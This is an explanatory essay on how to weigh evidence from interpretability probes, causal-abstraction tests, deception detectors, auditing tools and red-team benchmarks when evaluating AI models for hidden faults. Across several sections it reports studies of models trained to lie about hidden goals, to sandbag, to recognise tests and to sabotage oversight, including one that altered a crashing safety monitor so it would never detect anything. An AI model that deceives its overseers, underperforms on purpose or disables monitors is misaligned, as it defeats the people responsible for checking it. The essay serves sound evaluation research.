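A probe's average error, measured in bits, can't be lower than the uncertainty about the label that remains once the activations are known, so every probe gives a minimum for the information the activations hold about the label. For a yes/no label with even odds, the initial uncertainty is one bit. A probe with an average error of 0.6 bits shows that the activations hold at least 0.4 bits, and a better probe with an error of 0.1 bits raises that minimum to 0.9. On this view, evaluators should use the strongest probe they can train.

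A network can't add information about a label that wasn't in its input, and it loses none if it gives every input different activations. An untrained network that does this holds as much information about grammar as a trained one. The amount of information therefore can't show what a model has learned, though how easily it can be extracted might.

Voita and Titov (2020) measured ease of extraction by description length, which is the total number of bits used to send a list of labels to a receiver who already has the activations. The sender transmits the first few labels in full, and both sides train the same probe on them. The sender then uses the probe's predictions to compress the next batch, and both sides retrain on everything sent so far. They repeat this for each remaining batch.

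Without a probe, 1,000 yes/no labels with even odds take 1,000 bits to encode. A probe that learns the pattern from a few dozen examples might reduce the total to 150 bits, while one that needs most of the list might reduce it only to 700, even if both probes end up equally accurate. Description length thus penalises a probe that needs many training examples to succeed.

### Swapping activations between inputs

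All these methods measure whether a probe can recover a property, which doesn't show that the model uses it. To test whether it does, researchers change the activations and observe the effect on the output.

Causal abstraction is a framework for doing this systematically. A researcher proposes a simple algorithm that the network might be using, then checks whether the network and the algorithm respond to changes in the same way. For two-digit addition, the algorithm might add the ones digits, carry a one if the sum exceeds 9, and add the carry to the tens digits.

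An interchange intervention can test whether certain activations in a network represent the carry in addition. The researcher runs the network on "27 and 64", which needs a carry, and on "18 and 11", which doesn't, then copies those activations from the second run into the first and lets the network finish. If the activations do represent the carry, the answer should fall from 91 to 81. Interchange accuracy is the share of such swaps after which the network's output matches the algorithm's.

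A network rarely stores a variable in a single neuron, so researchers first apply an alignment map, a reversible function that turns the activations into new numbers, one or more of which should represent the variable. They swap those numbers and then reverse the map. They train the map to make the swaps succeed, so the test is a search whose strength depends on how flexible the map is. Most researchers allow only linear maps, typically rotations.

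### A map from any network to any algorithm

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that without such a limit the test becomes trivial. Any algorithm for a task can be aligned perfectly with any network, given five assumptions:

1. The possible inputs are countable, meaning that one could list them in order, as with all finite pieces of text.
2. The network never gives two different inputs the same activations at any layer.
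3. At every layer, some setting of the activations produces each possible output.
4. The network has enough layers and neurons to represent the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
5. The network solves the task.

They consider these assumptions reasonable but acknowledge that some networks violate the second or third.

The proof builds the map one layer at a time. It first makes each of the map's output numbers take a different value for every state the network can reach, which is possible because the reachable states are countable and the real numbers are not. Each output number then identifies the whole state, so a lookup table can convert any one of them into the value of the carry.

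A swap combines serial numbers from different inputs, usually in a combination that no ordinary input produces. The map has to turn this combination back into activations, but there is no restriction on which ones. By the third assumption, some activations produce the output that the algorithm requires, and the proof shows that there are more than enough of them to give each combination its own. In the addition example, the map assigns the combination an unused setting that makes the network answer 81. Every other combination is handled the same way, so every swap succeeds.

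The map in this proof is an enormous answer key. The proof requires only that the network be able to produce each answer, regardless of how it normally does addition.

### Random networks as a control

Sutter, Minder and colleagues also trained flexible maps on networks with random weights. The theorem assumes that the network solves the task, so it doesn't cover these networks, which can't do the tasks.

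One task was to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the right answer is "Juana". The proposed algorithm checks the order in which the names appear. With a non-linear map, interchange accuracy was 100% on randomly initialised language models of every size tested, from 31 million to 410 million parameters. On a simpler task, judging whether two pairs of items are either both matching or both mismatched, a small randomly initialised network reached over 80%.

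If a map between an algorithm and a network's internals scores 100% on a network that has learned nothing, the same score on a trained network is no evidence that the network uses the algorithm. A probe that predicts random labels has the same problem.

Weaker maps were more informative. The 410-million-parameter model began to learn the name task after about 3,000 training steps, but a map with eight layers was nearly perfect from the start of training. Maps with one or two layers became perfect only as training went on. A linear map came close to perfect only on the fully trained model, and its score followed the model's own accuracy more closely. The complexity of the map that an algorithm needs therefore provides information that is missing from the best achievable score.

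Claims about where a network stores a variable also depend on the type of map used. On the simpler task, linear maps worked much less well at the third layer than at earlier ones, but the difference disappeared with a non-linear map. The linear results alone might suggest that the network no longer used the variable by the third layer.

The theorem shows that a perfect map exists, but not that anyone could learn it from a reasonable amount of data or that a learned map would work on new inputs. Sutter, Minder and colleagues found that learned maps generalised to new sentences with familiar names, but interchange accuracy was low when they tested a map on names absent from its training data. A test on new names would therefore have exposed a map that only looked perfect, even though a test on new sentences with familiar names would not.

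Random weights are also a useful baseline for sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activations into a large set of features, only a few of which are active at once. Researchers look for a description of each feature, such as "mentions of money". Heap and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on transformers with random weights and found that the features scored about as well on automated measures of interpretability as those from trained models. A random network still responds differently to different words, so a feature that is active on the word "bank" may reflect the text rather than anything the model has learned. An evaluator who wants to attribute a feature to training should check that it doesn't also appear in a copy of the model with random weights.

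### Misleading results from linear maps

One response to the theorem is to keep the restriction to linear maps. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) notes that nobody had yet found a pretrained language model that represents a causal variable non-linearly. This gives the restriction some support, but less than it might seem, because most researchers had searched with linear maps.

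*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) showed that linear maps can mislead too. The paper starts with an imaginary language model that chooses correctly between "is" and "are". Someone adds a neuron that records whether a sentence's subject is male or female but has no connection to the output. A linear map can still make it look as though gender controls the verb.

Suppose a model has an unused neuron, *g*, that is −1 for "the man" and +1 for "the woman". A second value, *s*, controls the verb, so the model writes "is" when *s* is negative and "are" when it is positive. Both subjects are singular, so *s* is −1 for each. If a researcher copies *g* from the woman's sentence into the man's, *s* stays at −1 and the model still writes "is".

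The map could instead describe each sentence by *g* and *s* − *g*. The man's sentence is then (−1, 0). The researcher swaps in the woman's value of *g*, which gives (1, 0), and reverses the map. Since *s* − *g* is still 0 and *g* is now 1, *s* must also be 1, so the model writes "are". The swap appears to change only *g*, but it also changes *s*. Sutter, Yao and colleagues call the result a parasite feature, and they found one like it in Pythia-1B, a real model with no added neuron.

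Sutter, Yao and colleagues found a more worrying case in arithmetic addition, where a researcher would expect a model to compute the carry. Earlier work using rotations had failed to find the carry in Llama 3.1 8B. When the team allowed a rotation followed by an unrestricted linear change to two of the resulting numbers, the swaps worked well. But when they deleted those two dimensions from the model's activations, its accuracy on addition fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%. Deleting two random dimensions left it at about 99.1%.

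The model evidently didn't need the supposed carry to add. This isn't quite proof, because models can sometimes compensate for a missing part, but the layout of the activations supported the same conclusion. The direction that separated sums with a carry from sums without one was at right angles to the direction that changed the answer. The corresponding directions lined up for subject-verb number agreement, a feature the model does use.

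Unlike a probe, an interchange test shows that changing certain activations changes the output in a predictable way. It doesn't show that the model normally produces its output in that way. Deleting the activations tests whether the model needs them, and repeating the interchange on unfamiliar inputs tests whether the map has memorised its answers. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) notes that even exact agreement under interventions doesn't reveal where in the network each variable is represented.

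### When a stronger search is too reassuring

A stronger search for jailbreaks makes an evaluator more likely to conclude that a model is unsafe. With probes and maps, the effect of a stronger search depends on what the evaluator is looking for, which could be signs of deception or a reassuring mechanism, such as a step that checks each request for harm before the model answers.

| What the evaluator looks for | Risk with a weak tool | Risk with a strong tool |
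| --- | --- | --- |
| A fault, such as deception | Misses it and clears a faulty model | "Finds" it in a harmless model |
| A reassuring mechanism, such as a harm check | Misses it and distrusts a sound model | "Finds" it in a model that doesn't use it |

The bottom right cell is the dangerous one, because a developer who wants to show that a model is safe has a reason to keep making the map more flexible until the reassuring algorithm fits, and the theorem guarantees that it eventually will. A cautious evaluator therefore uses a powerful tool to look for faults and a restricted one to look for reassurance. In both cases, the evaluator should also report what the tool finds in a network that can't have the property.

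### Deception probes outside their training data

Probes for deception have the same problems in practice. Researchers usually score them by AUC, the probability that a probe gives a randomly chosen lie a higher deception score than a randomly chosen honest answer. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a lower AUC means the probe tends to score honest answers as more deceptive than lies.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) trained a well-known probe to distinguish between two cases. The model receives the same factual statement after an instruction to be honest in one case and after an instruction to be deceptive in the other. The researchers cut off the end of each statement so that the probe couldn't rely on whether the statement was true.

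Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, tested this kind of probe on ten sets of deceptive and honest answers. Its average AUC was 0.689, and it was only 0.374 on a set in which models were pressured to deny facts they had learned. Probes trained and tested on the same set reached an AUC of at least 0.993 on nine of the ten sets. The models' internals therefore contained the information needed to detect deception, but a probe trained on one kind of deception often missed other kinds.

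They then trained 2,000 probes with different settings. The wording of the instructions accounted for 70.6% of the variation in performance, far more than the layer or the training facts. Choosing one probe for its average performance on separate validation data raised the mean AUC to 0.721. Choosing the best probe for each set raised it to 0.797. They made that second choice after seeing the results, so part of the gain is probably luck, as it is when an evaluator reports only the worst of many scenarios. Their experiments on synthetic data suggest that part of the gain is real if evaluators know in advance which kind of deception to expect.

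### What a deception probe may be detecting

A probe can do well by detecting something that usually accompanies lying rather than lying itself. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) describes earlier work in which linear probes failed when statements changed from affirmative to negative, apparently because the probes had partly learned to detect negation.

von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, looked for such shortcuts. They had three models answer factual questions both normally and in the role of characters who deny well-known facts, such as a flat-earther. Most earlier probes separated the true answers from the false ones fairly well. But every false answer followed a role-play prompt and every true one didn't, so a probe could succeed by detecting the prompt. The researchers therefore placed both answers after the same role-play prompt.

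In another test, a model had to answer "What is 7 + 6?" in square brackets. The correct answer broke the format, as in "(13)", and the wrong one followed it, as in "[11]". The table gives AUCs for four of the probes on Llama 3.3 70B.

| Training data | Different prompts | Same prompt | Format test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Honest and dishonest instructions | 0.86 | 0.44 | 0.17 |
| Answers to "Did you lie?" | 0.90 | 0.33 | 0.14 |
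| Honest and dishonest replies to the same prompt | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.03 |
| Facts, including cases where the instruction requires a false answer | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.00 |

The first three probes seem to treat obedience as honesty, so they could label a model honest when it lies on instruction and dishonest when it tells the truth against instructions. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) similarly reports that many lie detectors did badly when the prompt asked for a dishonest speaker, which made a true statement the unexpected one.

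The last row is von Klinski and colleagues' own probe. They designed its training data to break the link between honesty and obedience, so its perfect score on the format test is unsurprising. Its 0.98 on the role-play answers is better evidence, because they didn't train it on those characters. But it may still rely on other shortcuts. On Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe scored almost perfectly on all three of their tests for shortcuts, but only 0.17 when both answers followed the same role-play prompt.

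Whether the probes were wrong about the role-play answers also depends on what counts as a lie. Von Klinski and colleagues count a statement as a lie if it contradicts the answer the model gives as an ordinary assistant. Someone who thinks an actor isn't lying might want a probe that doesn't flag role-play.

### Models trained to lie

Evaluators worry most about a model that acquired a secret in training and hides it. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) built 13 such models at AISI. For example, one set of models assumed that the user was female but denied knowing the user's gender. The researchers kept only answers where the model's written reasoning showed that it knew the truth, because a model that has merely learned to repeat a false statement may not be lying.

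They set each detector's threshold so that it flagged 1% of ordinary answers. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies a detector flags and the share of honest answers it does not flag, so random guessing scores 0.5. The table gives medians.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, told to lie | Balanced accuracy, trained to lie | AUC, told to lie | AUC, trained to lie |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
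| Probe trained on honest and dishonest instructions | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Probe trained on "Did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Classifier based on answers to unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

The first probe still ranked lies above honest answers 75% of the time, but its verdicts were hardly better than guesses. Part of the failure therefore came from the threshold, which didn't carry over to the new models. To set a better one, an evaluator would need examples of the suspect model's lies and honest answers, which the evaluator doesn't have.

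Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported that their probe caught at least 96% of lies with a 1% false alarm rate. Cooney and colleagues later found a discrepancy in the code that set the threshold, and correcting it lowered the figure to 73.2%. Even a 1% false alarm rate can be too high for routine monitoring, since it would produce 10,000 false alarms per million honest answers.

The best detector on the models trained to lie was a language model that read their written reasoning, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82. But the researchers had selected the lies by checking that same reasoning, which gave this detector an advantage. Cooney and colleagues conclude that current detectors can't support confident claims about what a model believes but may still be useful alongside other evidence.

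### Larger probes and more varied data

Four months later, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, got much better results on seven similar models from Cooney and colleagues and one of their own. They trained larger probes on about 163,000 conversations covering many kinds of falsehood. Their most flexible probe reads six layers and many words at once. They asked each model whether it had a particular hidden goal, and compared its false denials with its honest denials of goals it didn't have.

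The AUC was between 0.90 and 0.997 for five of the eight models, 0.81 and 0.83 for two that hid an assumption about the user's gender, and 0.63 for one that deliberately did badly at mathematics. So the earlier failures came at least partly from weak probes and narrow data. An evaluator who concluded from those failures that the activations held no trace of the lies would have been wrong.

Two details make the result less impressive. The researchers used only lies that a reader of the model's reasoning could identify, which may have left out the hardest cases. They also tried a much simpler method, which was to ask the model whether it had answered truthfully and compare the probabilities it gave to "Yes" and "No". This had a median AUC of 0.913, against 0.908 for the flexible probe.

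Hollinsworth and colleagues argue that the probe worked properly on the mathematics model, because that model may not have believed it had a hidden goal. When they included an example of its bad behaviour in the conversation, the probe's AUC rose from 0.63 to 0.93. Their explanation is plausible, and a separate tool for reading activations gave it some support. But if evaluators can explain any miss by saying the model held no belief, they will find it hard to show that a probe has failed.

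The researchers also trained their own model, which steered business customers towards a fictional company called Bird Labs and denied doing so, but behaved normally with free users. With business customers, the probe caught 94% of the false denials at a false alarm rate of 2%. When free users asked about the same goal, the model gave the same denial, this time truthfully, and the probe flagged only 2% of these denials. A probe that reacted only to the mention of Bird Labs should have flagged both, so this is good evidence that the probe detects something closer to belief. An evaluator who tested the model only as a free user would probably have cleared it.

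## How much evidence a success or a failure carries

An evaluator needs both of the Bird Labs probe's figures, 94% and 2%, to know how much evidence a flag provides, and needs the corresponding figures for any other search. Let *q*₁ be the chance that a search reports the fault when the model has it, and *q*₀ the chance that it reports the fault when the model doesn't. A success here means the search reports the fault, and a failure means it reports nothing.

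### From error rates to odds

Before the search, the evaluator has some opinion about the model, which is easiest to write as odds. A 10% chance of a fault is odds of 1 to 9. The chance that the model has the fault and the search succeeds is P(fault) × *q*₁. The chance that the model lacks the fault and the search succeeds anyway is P(no fault) × *q*₀. After a success these are the only two possibilities left, so the new odds are one divided by the other:

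odds after a success = [P(fault) / P(no fault)] × *q*₁ / *q*₀

The search fails with probability 1 − *q*₁ if the fault is present and 1 − *q*₀ if it is absent, so the same step gives

odds after a failure = [P(fault) / P(no fault)] × (1 − *q*₁) / (1 − *q*₀)

Each multiplier is a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the result if the model has the fault divided by its probability if the model does not. A result with a ratio of 1 is no evidence either way. Statisticians often express the ratio in bits by taking its base-2 logarithm, so one bit doubles or halves the odds. For the Bird Labs probe, a flag multiplies the odds of a lie by 47, and the absence of a flag multiplies them by about 0.06.

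### A weak search and a strong one

The table compares two imaginary searches using illustrative numbers. The last two columns show the updated probabilities for an evaluator who started at 10%.

| Search | *q*₁ | *q*₀ | Evidence from a success | Evidence from a failure | Chance of a fault after a success | Chance of a fault after a failure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weak | 0.1 | 0.001 | 6.6 bits (odds × 100) | 0.15 bits (odds × 0.90) | 92% | 9.1% |
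| Strong | 0.999 | 0.9 | 0.15 bits (odds × 1.11) | 6.6 bits (odds × 0.01) | 11% | 0.1% |

An evaluator learns most when a weak search succeeds or a strong search fails. A weak search failing or a strong search succeeding barely changes the evaluator's mind, but these results are more common. With a prior of 10%, the weak search will fail about 99 times in 100, and the strong one will succeed about 91 times in 100.

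Numbers like these can result from a change in the number of attempts. The imaginary models A and B from the first section fail once in 1,000 and once in 100,000 attempts. With 100 attempts at each, *q*₁ is 9.5% and *q*₀ is 0.1%. With 230,000 attempts, *q*₀ is 90% and *q*₁ is practically 100%. Making more attempts raises both rates, so that a successful search becomes weaker evidence and a failed search becomes stronger evidence.

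### What a success is evidence of

A judge that scores single attempts also has a likelihood ratio. *Agentic Security* (2026) estimates that simple pattern-matching judges flag about 90% of real successes and 30% of harmless answers, which gives a ratio of 3. If 1% of attempts succeed, the ratio must be above 99 before a reported success is more likely to be real than false.

A person can remove most of this error by checking the harmful answer and reproducing it. *q*₀ then depends on how the evaluator defined the fault. If the fault is that some prompt makes the model write malware, no prompt will make a model without the fault do so, and a confirmed success is close to proof however long the search was. If the fault is that an amateur can break the model within fifty tries, many models without the fault will still break under a million attempts, so *q*₀ is close to 1 for a search that long.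 The strong search in the table could therefore have the *q*₀ it does even if it scores every attempt correctly.

Researchers at Anthropic likewise say that when a deliberate search finds a misaligned act, its implications depend on whether a similar situation could plausibly arise in deployment and whether the model would behave the same way there.

### What a clean benchmark rules out

In a single-author preprint, Kaur applies the formula for failures to benchmarks and red-teaming. Kaur says that the mathematics is elementary and that the harm rates are assumptions. Most of the formulas were correct when checked, but two of the conclusions need qualifying.

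Setting the chance of *n* clean prompts in a row, (1 − *p*)^*n*, to 5% and solving for the harm rate *p* gives a 95% upper limit on that rate:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

AdvBench has 520 prompts. If a model gives no harmful answers to any of them, the 95% upper confidence limit on its rate of harmful answers is 0.57%, or about one in 174. The usual shortcut, 3/*n*, gives nearly the same figure.

A clean result does little to distinguish between failure rates below the limit. A model that fails once in 1,000 prompts has a 59% chance of passing all 520, and a model that fails half as often has a 77% chance. A clean result therefore multiplies the odds of the higher rate by only 0.77. Someone who thought the two rates equally likely would lower their probability for the higher one from 50% to about 44%.

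The next table gives Kaur's figures for how many clean prompts it takes to cut those odds by a factor of ten. In each row, the alternative is a model that fails half as often.

| Harm rate in question | Clean prompts needed |
| --- | --- |
| 1 in 100 | 458 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 4,602 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 46,049 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 460,514 |

Kaur takes 100,000 prompts as the practical limit and concludes that no feasible benchmark can settle the last case. The limit is debatable, since Biroli scored four million answers from one small model, though these answered only 400 requests. But the number of prompts needed grows in proportion to the rarity of the harm, so a larger budget would only extend testing to somewhat rarer harms.

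Above a certain harm rate, a clean result is stronger evidence than a single harmful answer, but this conclusion needs qualifying because both results can favour the safer model. If the two models being compared have harm rates of 1% and 0.5%, a clean run of 520 prompts gives 3.8 bits of evidence for the safer rate, and a run with one harmful answer still gives 2.8. The first model would be expected to give about five harmful answers and the second two or three, so a single harmful answer is fewer than expected at either rate. Kaur notes this reversal, which happens when the higher rate is above about 0.27% and the lower is half that. A clean result outweighs a harmful answer that counts against the model only in a narrow band, when the higher rate is between about 0.13% and 0.27%.

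For capabilities, Kaur gives the likelihood ratio of a reproduced success as 1/ε, where ε is the false positive rate. This is correct only if the search always finds the capability when it is present. In general the ratio is *q*₁/ε, where *q*₁ is the probability that the search finds a capability that is present. If *q*₁ is 0.1, the ratio is a tenth of what Kaur's formula gives.

All of this applies only to prompts like those in the test. Kaur compared two benchmarks with 9,089 real user queries and found that the benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to each other as to the queries. This difference is a reason not to treat a clean benchmark result as a failure rate for ordinary use, but it doesn't show that the benchmarks are unlike real attacks, which their designers wanted to imitate.

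### Correlated prompts and repeated campaigns

The formula also assumes that the prompts are independent. Many benchmark prompts are variations on a few templates, and a model that refuses one variation will probably refuse the others. The standard correction divides the number of prompts by

1 + (*m* − 1) × ρ

where *m* is the average number of prompts per template and ρ is the correlation between answers to the same template. With 25 prompts per template and a correlation of only 0.1, the divisor is 3.4, and 520 prompts are worth about 153 independent ones. As a rough guide, that raises the upper limit after a clean result from 0.57% to 1.9%. For a proper interval, Kaur recommends a model that lets the harm rate vary between templates.

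Repeated answers to one prompt raise the same problem. Kaur cites Anthropic's report on Claude 2, in which the model gave a harmful answer to four of 328 prompts. But the testers had sampled five answers to each prompt, 1,640 in all. The model could have given anywhere from four to 20 harmful answers, so the rate per answer, which matters more to users, could vary by a factor of five.

Kaur counts an adaptive attacker's whole campaign as one trial, even if an expert sends 100 prompts, each based on the last reply. To repeat the trial independently, someone else has to start again without the first expert's notes. One trial can still provide a lot of evidence. If a campaign has a *q*₁ of 0.9 and a *q*₀ of 0.1, its failure gives 3.17 bits, as much as about 4,400 clean benchmark prompts with a *q*₁ of 0.001 and a *q*₀ of 0.0005. If the campaign's *q*₀ is 0.85 instead, five failures together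 give only 2.92 bits. The success rate against faulty models is the same in both cases, so that rate alone doesn't determine how much evidence a failure provides.

Multiplying the evidence from several campaigns can overstate the total. By Kaur's formula, five failures of the better campaign divide the odds of a fault by 59,049. But suppose the campaign always catches eight faulty models out of nine, and the ninth has a kind of fault that the method can't detect, so the campaign is as likely to fail on it as on a clean model. Its *q*₁ is still 0.9. The first failure divides the odds by nine, but further failures add nothing, because every faulty model that survived the first campaign will do as well as a clean one in the rest. New attackers help only if they use new methods. Kaur makes the related point that when a model recognises a test and adopts one strategy for all of it, the total evidence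 is capped, however many trials are run.

### How much evidence is enough

Kaur derives the amount of evidence a developer needs from the costs of the two possible mistakes. Let *L* be how many times worse it is to release an unsafe model than to delay a safe one. Releasing is the better choice if the odds of a fault are no higher than 1/*L*. Since the odds after a failed search are the prior odds times the likelihood ratio, the ratio must be no higher than

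τ = 1 / (*L* × prior odds)

If an unsafe release is 100 times worse than a delay and the prior odds are even, τ is 0.01. The strong search in the table just meets this threshold when it finds nothing. A benchmark would need 915 clean prompts for a harm rate of 1 in 100, but 92,097 for a rate of 1 in 10,000. If the prior chance of a fault is only 10%, τ rises to 0.09, and the weak search would have to find nothing in 24 independent runs in a row.

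Kaur says the threshold is not arbitrary. That is true once someone has chosen *L* and the prior odds, but people can disagree widely about both. A developer who starts with odds of 1 to 1,000 and sets *L* at 100 gets a threshold of 10, which permits release without any test. If an evaluator publishes the likelihood ratio separately, a more sceptical reader can apply it to different prior odds.

### Measuring the two rates with controls

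To estimate *q*₁, evaluators have to run the search on positive controls, which are models known to have the fault. Running it on negative controls, which are models known or assumed to lack the fault, gives an upper limit on *q*₀. Kaur observes that AI companies often build models with known faults but almost never report how often their searches find those faults.

In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage Anthropic's work and added two harmless versions. The auditing tool Petri generated about 2,100 transcripts. A researcher who didn't know which models were which had two hours to study the results, and he identified all five correctly.

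The counts alone are weak evidence. By the zero-event formula, three catches out of three are compatible with a *q*₁ as low as 37%, and two negative controls without a false alarm are compatible with a *q*₀ as high as 78%. At those extremes the false-alarm rate would exceed the catch rate, and the audit's result would be misleading. An evaluator needs 59 negative controls without a false alarm to show that *q*₀ is below 5%, and 299 to show that it is below 1%.

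The content of the transcripts is more convincing. One saboteur, asked to repair a safety monitor that kept crashing, changed it so that it would never detect anything. But the automated auditor's report and scores identified only one of the three saboteurs. The researcher found the other two by reading the transcripts that had scored highest for worrying behaviour. The three catches are therefore evidence about the tool and the researcher together, and a company that used the tool without a human reader couldn't rely on them.

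In the first phase of AISI's sandbagging game, the blue team accused one of the two sandbaggers and all three harmless models. Taken literally, these results make *q*₁ 0.5 and *q*₀ 1, so an accusation halved the odds that a model was a sandbagger. Taylor and colleagues rightly decline to estimate error rates from so few models, but a record like this gives no reason to trust an accusation.

### One search, many values of *q*₁

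*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) provides a larger set of positive controls. The researchers planted 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or secretly favouring Russia's interests, in 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B. An AI investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. A run counted as a success if any guess was right. With ordinary chat access, the investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best extra tool, which had another model write varied openings for the tested model to continue, raised this to 58.0%.

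The averages hide large differences between faults. With chat access alone, the investigator identified a model's excessive concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but a habit of deferring to mistaken users in only 17 of 64. The success rate also depended on how the researchers planted the behaviour. Averaged across tools, it was 51.3% for models that learned the behaviour from documents describing it and received the milder training against confessing. It was 22.2% for models that learned it from example conversations and received the stronger training.

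Even if the investigator never raised a false alarm, an audit that found no fault would multiply the odds of a fault by 0.49 on the easiest kind of model and 0.78 on the hardest. An evaluator who started with a 10% probability of a fault would end at about 5% in the first case and 8% in the second. An evaluator who didn't know which kind of control the real model resembled wouldn't know which figure to use.

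AuditBench can't supply *q*₀, because its main experiments include no model without a planted behaviour. The investigator also has to make ten guesses in every run, so it would always accuse a clean model of something. The success rates measure how often it names a planted behaviour, but not how much evidence its guesses provide when nobody knows whether a model has one.

### Whether planted faults resemble natural ones

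A positive control is useful only if the search finds the planted fault about as often as it would find a natural one. There is evidence that planted faults can be easier to find. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) compared 33 models trained for one narrow purpose with the models they came from. An automated investigator could work out each model's purpose from the differences in activations, even on unrelated text. The paper concludes that these traces are artificially strong, because companies normally train on much more varied data. A tool that detects such traces would have a higher *q*₁ on the controls than on a real model.

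But the bias can also go the other way, because a damaged control can make a search look weaker than it is. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, examined 80 small models that other researchers had trained to follow a hidden rule, for instance about whether to buy a car. The training had taught the models to answer only "yes" or "no", and one of them gave no reason when asked to explain its decision. The team planted the same rules again with a gentler method that restored much of the lost ability. The more general ability a model recovered, the easier its rule tended to become to find with the logit lens, a tool that translates a model's intermediate activations into words. In a separate set of 19 models, the logit lens also worked better on those that had kept more of their general knowledge.

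Taylor and colleagues add that when a red team trains a model to hide its ability, the resulting sandbagging may be harder to detect than sandbagging that arises by accident, even if password-locked models are unusually easy to unlock.

Wang and colleagues recommend checking a control before using it. It should show the fault when the trigger is present and not otherwise, keep the original model's knowledge and conversational ability, and produce reasoning and activations that don't reveal the fault. If a control fails these checks, they suggest averaging its weights with the original model's, which weakens the planted behaviour a little but repairs much of the damage. These checks make a control more realistic as a language model, but they can't establish that a naturally developed fault would look like the planted one. The best an evaluator can do is use many kinds of control and report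 the lowest *q*₁ along with the average.

### Doing without a certified safe model

Negative controls face a more basic objection, which is that nobody can certify that a model is safe. If some of the supposedly clean controls secretly have the fault, part of the measured false alarm rate is really correct detection. Suppose a share *c* of the controls have the fault. The measured rate will be

*c* × *q*₁ + (1 − *c*) × *q*₀

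If some of the negative controls are faulty, the measured *q*₀ is higher than the true *q*₀, as long as *q*₁ is higher than *q*₀. With a *q*₁ of 0.9, a true *q*₀ of 0.05 and a fifth of the controls faulty, the evaluator would measure 0.22. A success would then appear to multiply the odds by 4 instead of 18, and a failure by 0.13 instead of 0.11. Both results would look like weaker evidence than they are, so the error is cautious. A negative control can therefore give a useful upper limit on *q*₀ even without a certificate of safety.

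A more serious mistake is to choose controls that are too well behaved. Harmless models without odd habits would have made the blue team's methods in the sandbagging game look better. Treutlein and colleagues' harmless models misbehaved more than Anthropic's released ones, which made the test harder. The saboteurs would have stood out immediately next to an ordinary Claude model. Some searches allow comparisons that don't depend on anyone's opinion of which model is safe, such as networks with random weights for probes or human participants for metamers.

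Test recognition is harder to allow for. Suppose a search has a *q*₁ of 0.9 and a *q*₀ of 0.1 on controls that never notice the test, but a faulty model notices it half the time and then behaves like a clean one. The real *q*₁ is then 0.5, and a failed search multiplies the odds of a fault by 0.56 instead of 0.11. Kaur describes this as the sharpest form of the sandbagging problem, and Treutlein and colleagues list it among the things they didn't test.

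In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic argues that severe hidden misalignment throughout a model's behaviour is unlikely, partly because of what its alignment assessment found. Its other reasons, such as experience with earlier models, serve as prior odds. How much the assessment adds to them depends on *q*₁ for a model that hides its aims, but the saboteur experiment measured *q*₁ for models that did not try to hide theirs.

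### Severe testing

In a related standard from the philosophy of science, Mayo (2024) holds that there is evidence for a claim only to the extent that it has passed a test that would probably have found a flaw in it if there were one. Mayo calls this probability the severity of the test. Mayo and Spanos (2006), in *Severe Testing as a Basic Concept in a Neyman–Pearson Philosophy of Induction*, use severity to explain why a statistical test's error rates matter to what people may infer from its result.

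If a search finds nothing, the claim that the model lacks the fault passes with severity *q*₁, which is 0.999 for the strong search in the table and 0.1 for the weak one. If a search succeeds, the claim that the model has the fault passes with severity 1 − *q*₀, which is 0.999 for the weak search and 0.1 for the strong one. The same results are therefore informative under both approaches.

A test can be severe for one claim and not for another. *Beyond subjective and objective in statistics* (2015) states the severity principle for the absence of a particular discrepancy, which is what an evaluator with a clean benchmark result is trying to establish. If a model's harm rate were 1%, it would have a 99.5% chance of giving at least one harmful answer in 520 prompts. If the rate were 0.1%, the chance would be 41%. A clean result is therefore a severe test of the claim that the rate is below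 1%, but not of the claim that it is below 0.1%.

The approaches can disagree because severity uses one error rate at a time. A search with a *q*₁ of 0.999 and a *q*₀ of 0.998 almost always reports a fault. If it finds nothing, the severity is 0.999, but the likelihood ratio is only 0.5. A defender of severity could answer that a result that clean models produce only 0.2% of the time hardly fits the claim that the model is clean. Likelihood ratios handle this case more simply, but they leave out some information. *The Certainty Bound* (2026), which uses *q*₁/*q*₀ as a measure of something like severity, points out that a single ratio doesn't record which specific error the test was looking for. This matters because, in the AuditBench results, the same investigator was very good at finding one fault and poor at finding another.

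Mayo (2025) discusses critics who think that severity shouldn't affect inference. They appeal to the likelihood principle, which holds that only the probability of the actual data under each hypothesis matters, not what the procedure might have found instead. Suppose one red-teamer plans 100 independent attempts and finds one failure, on the last. Another plans to continue until a failure appears, and also finds the first one on the hundredth attempt. Both full records give the same likelihood ratio, about 4, for a harm rate of 1% over one of 0.1%. But if each red-teamer reports only that the search found a failure, the ratio is 6.7 for the first report and 1 for the second, because a search without a limit eventually finds a failure at either rate. Evaluators can avoid much of this dispute by publishing every attempt.

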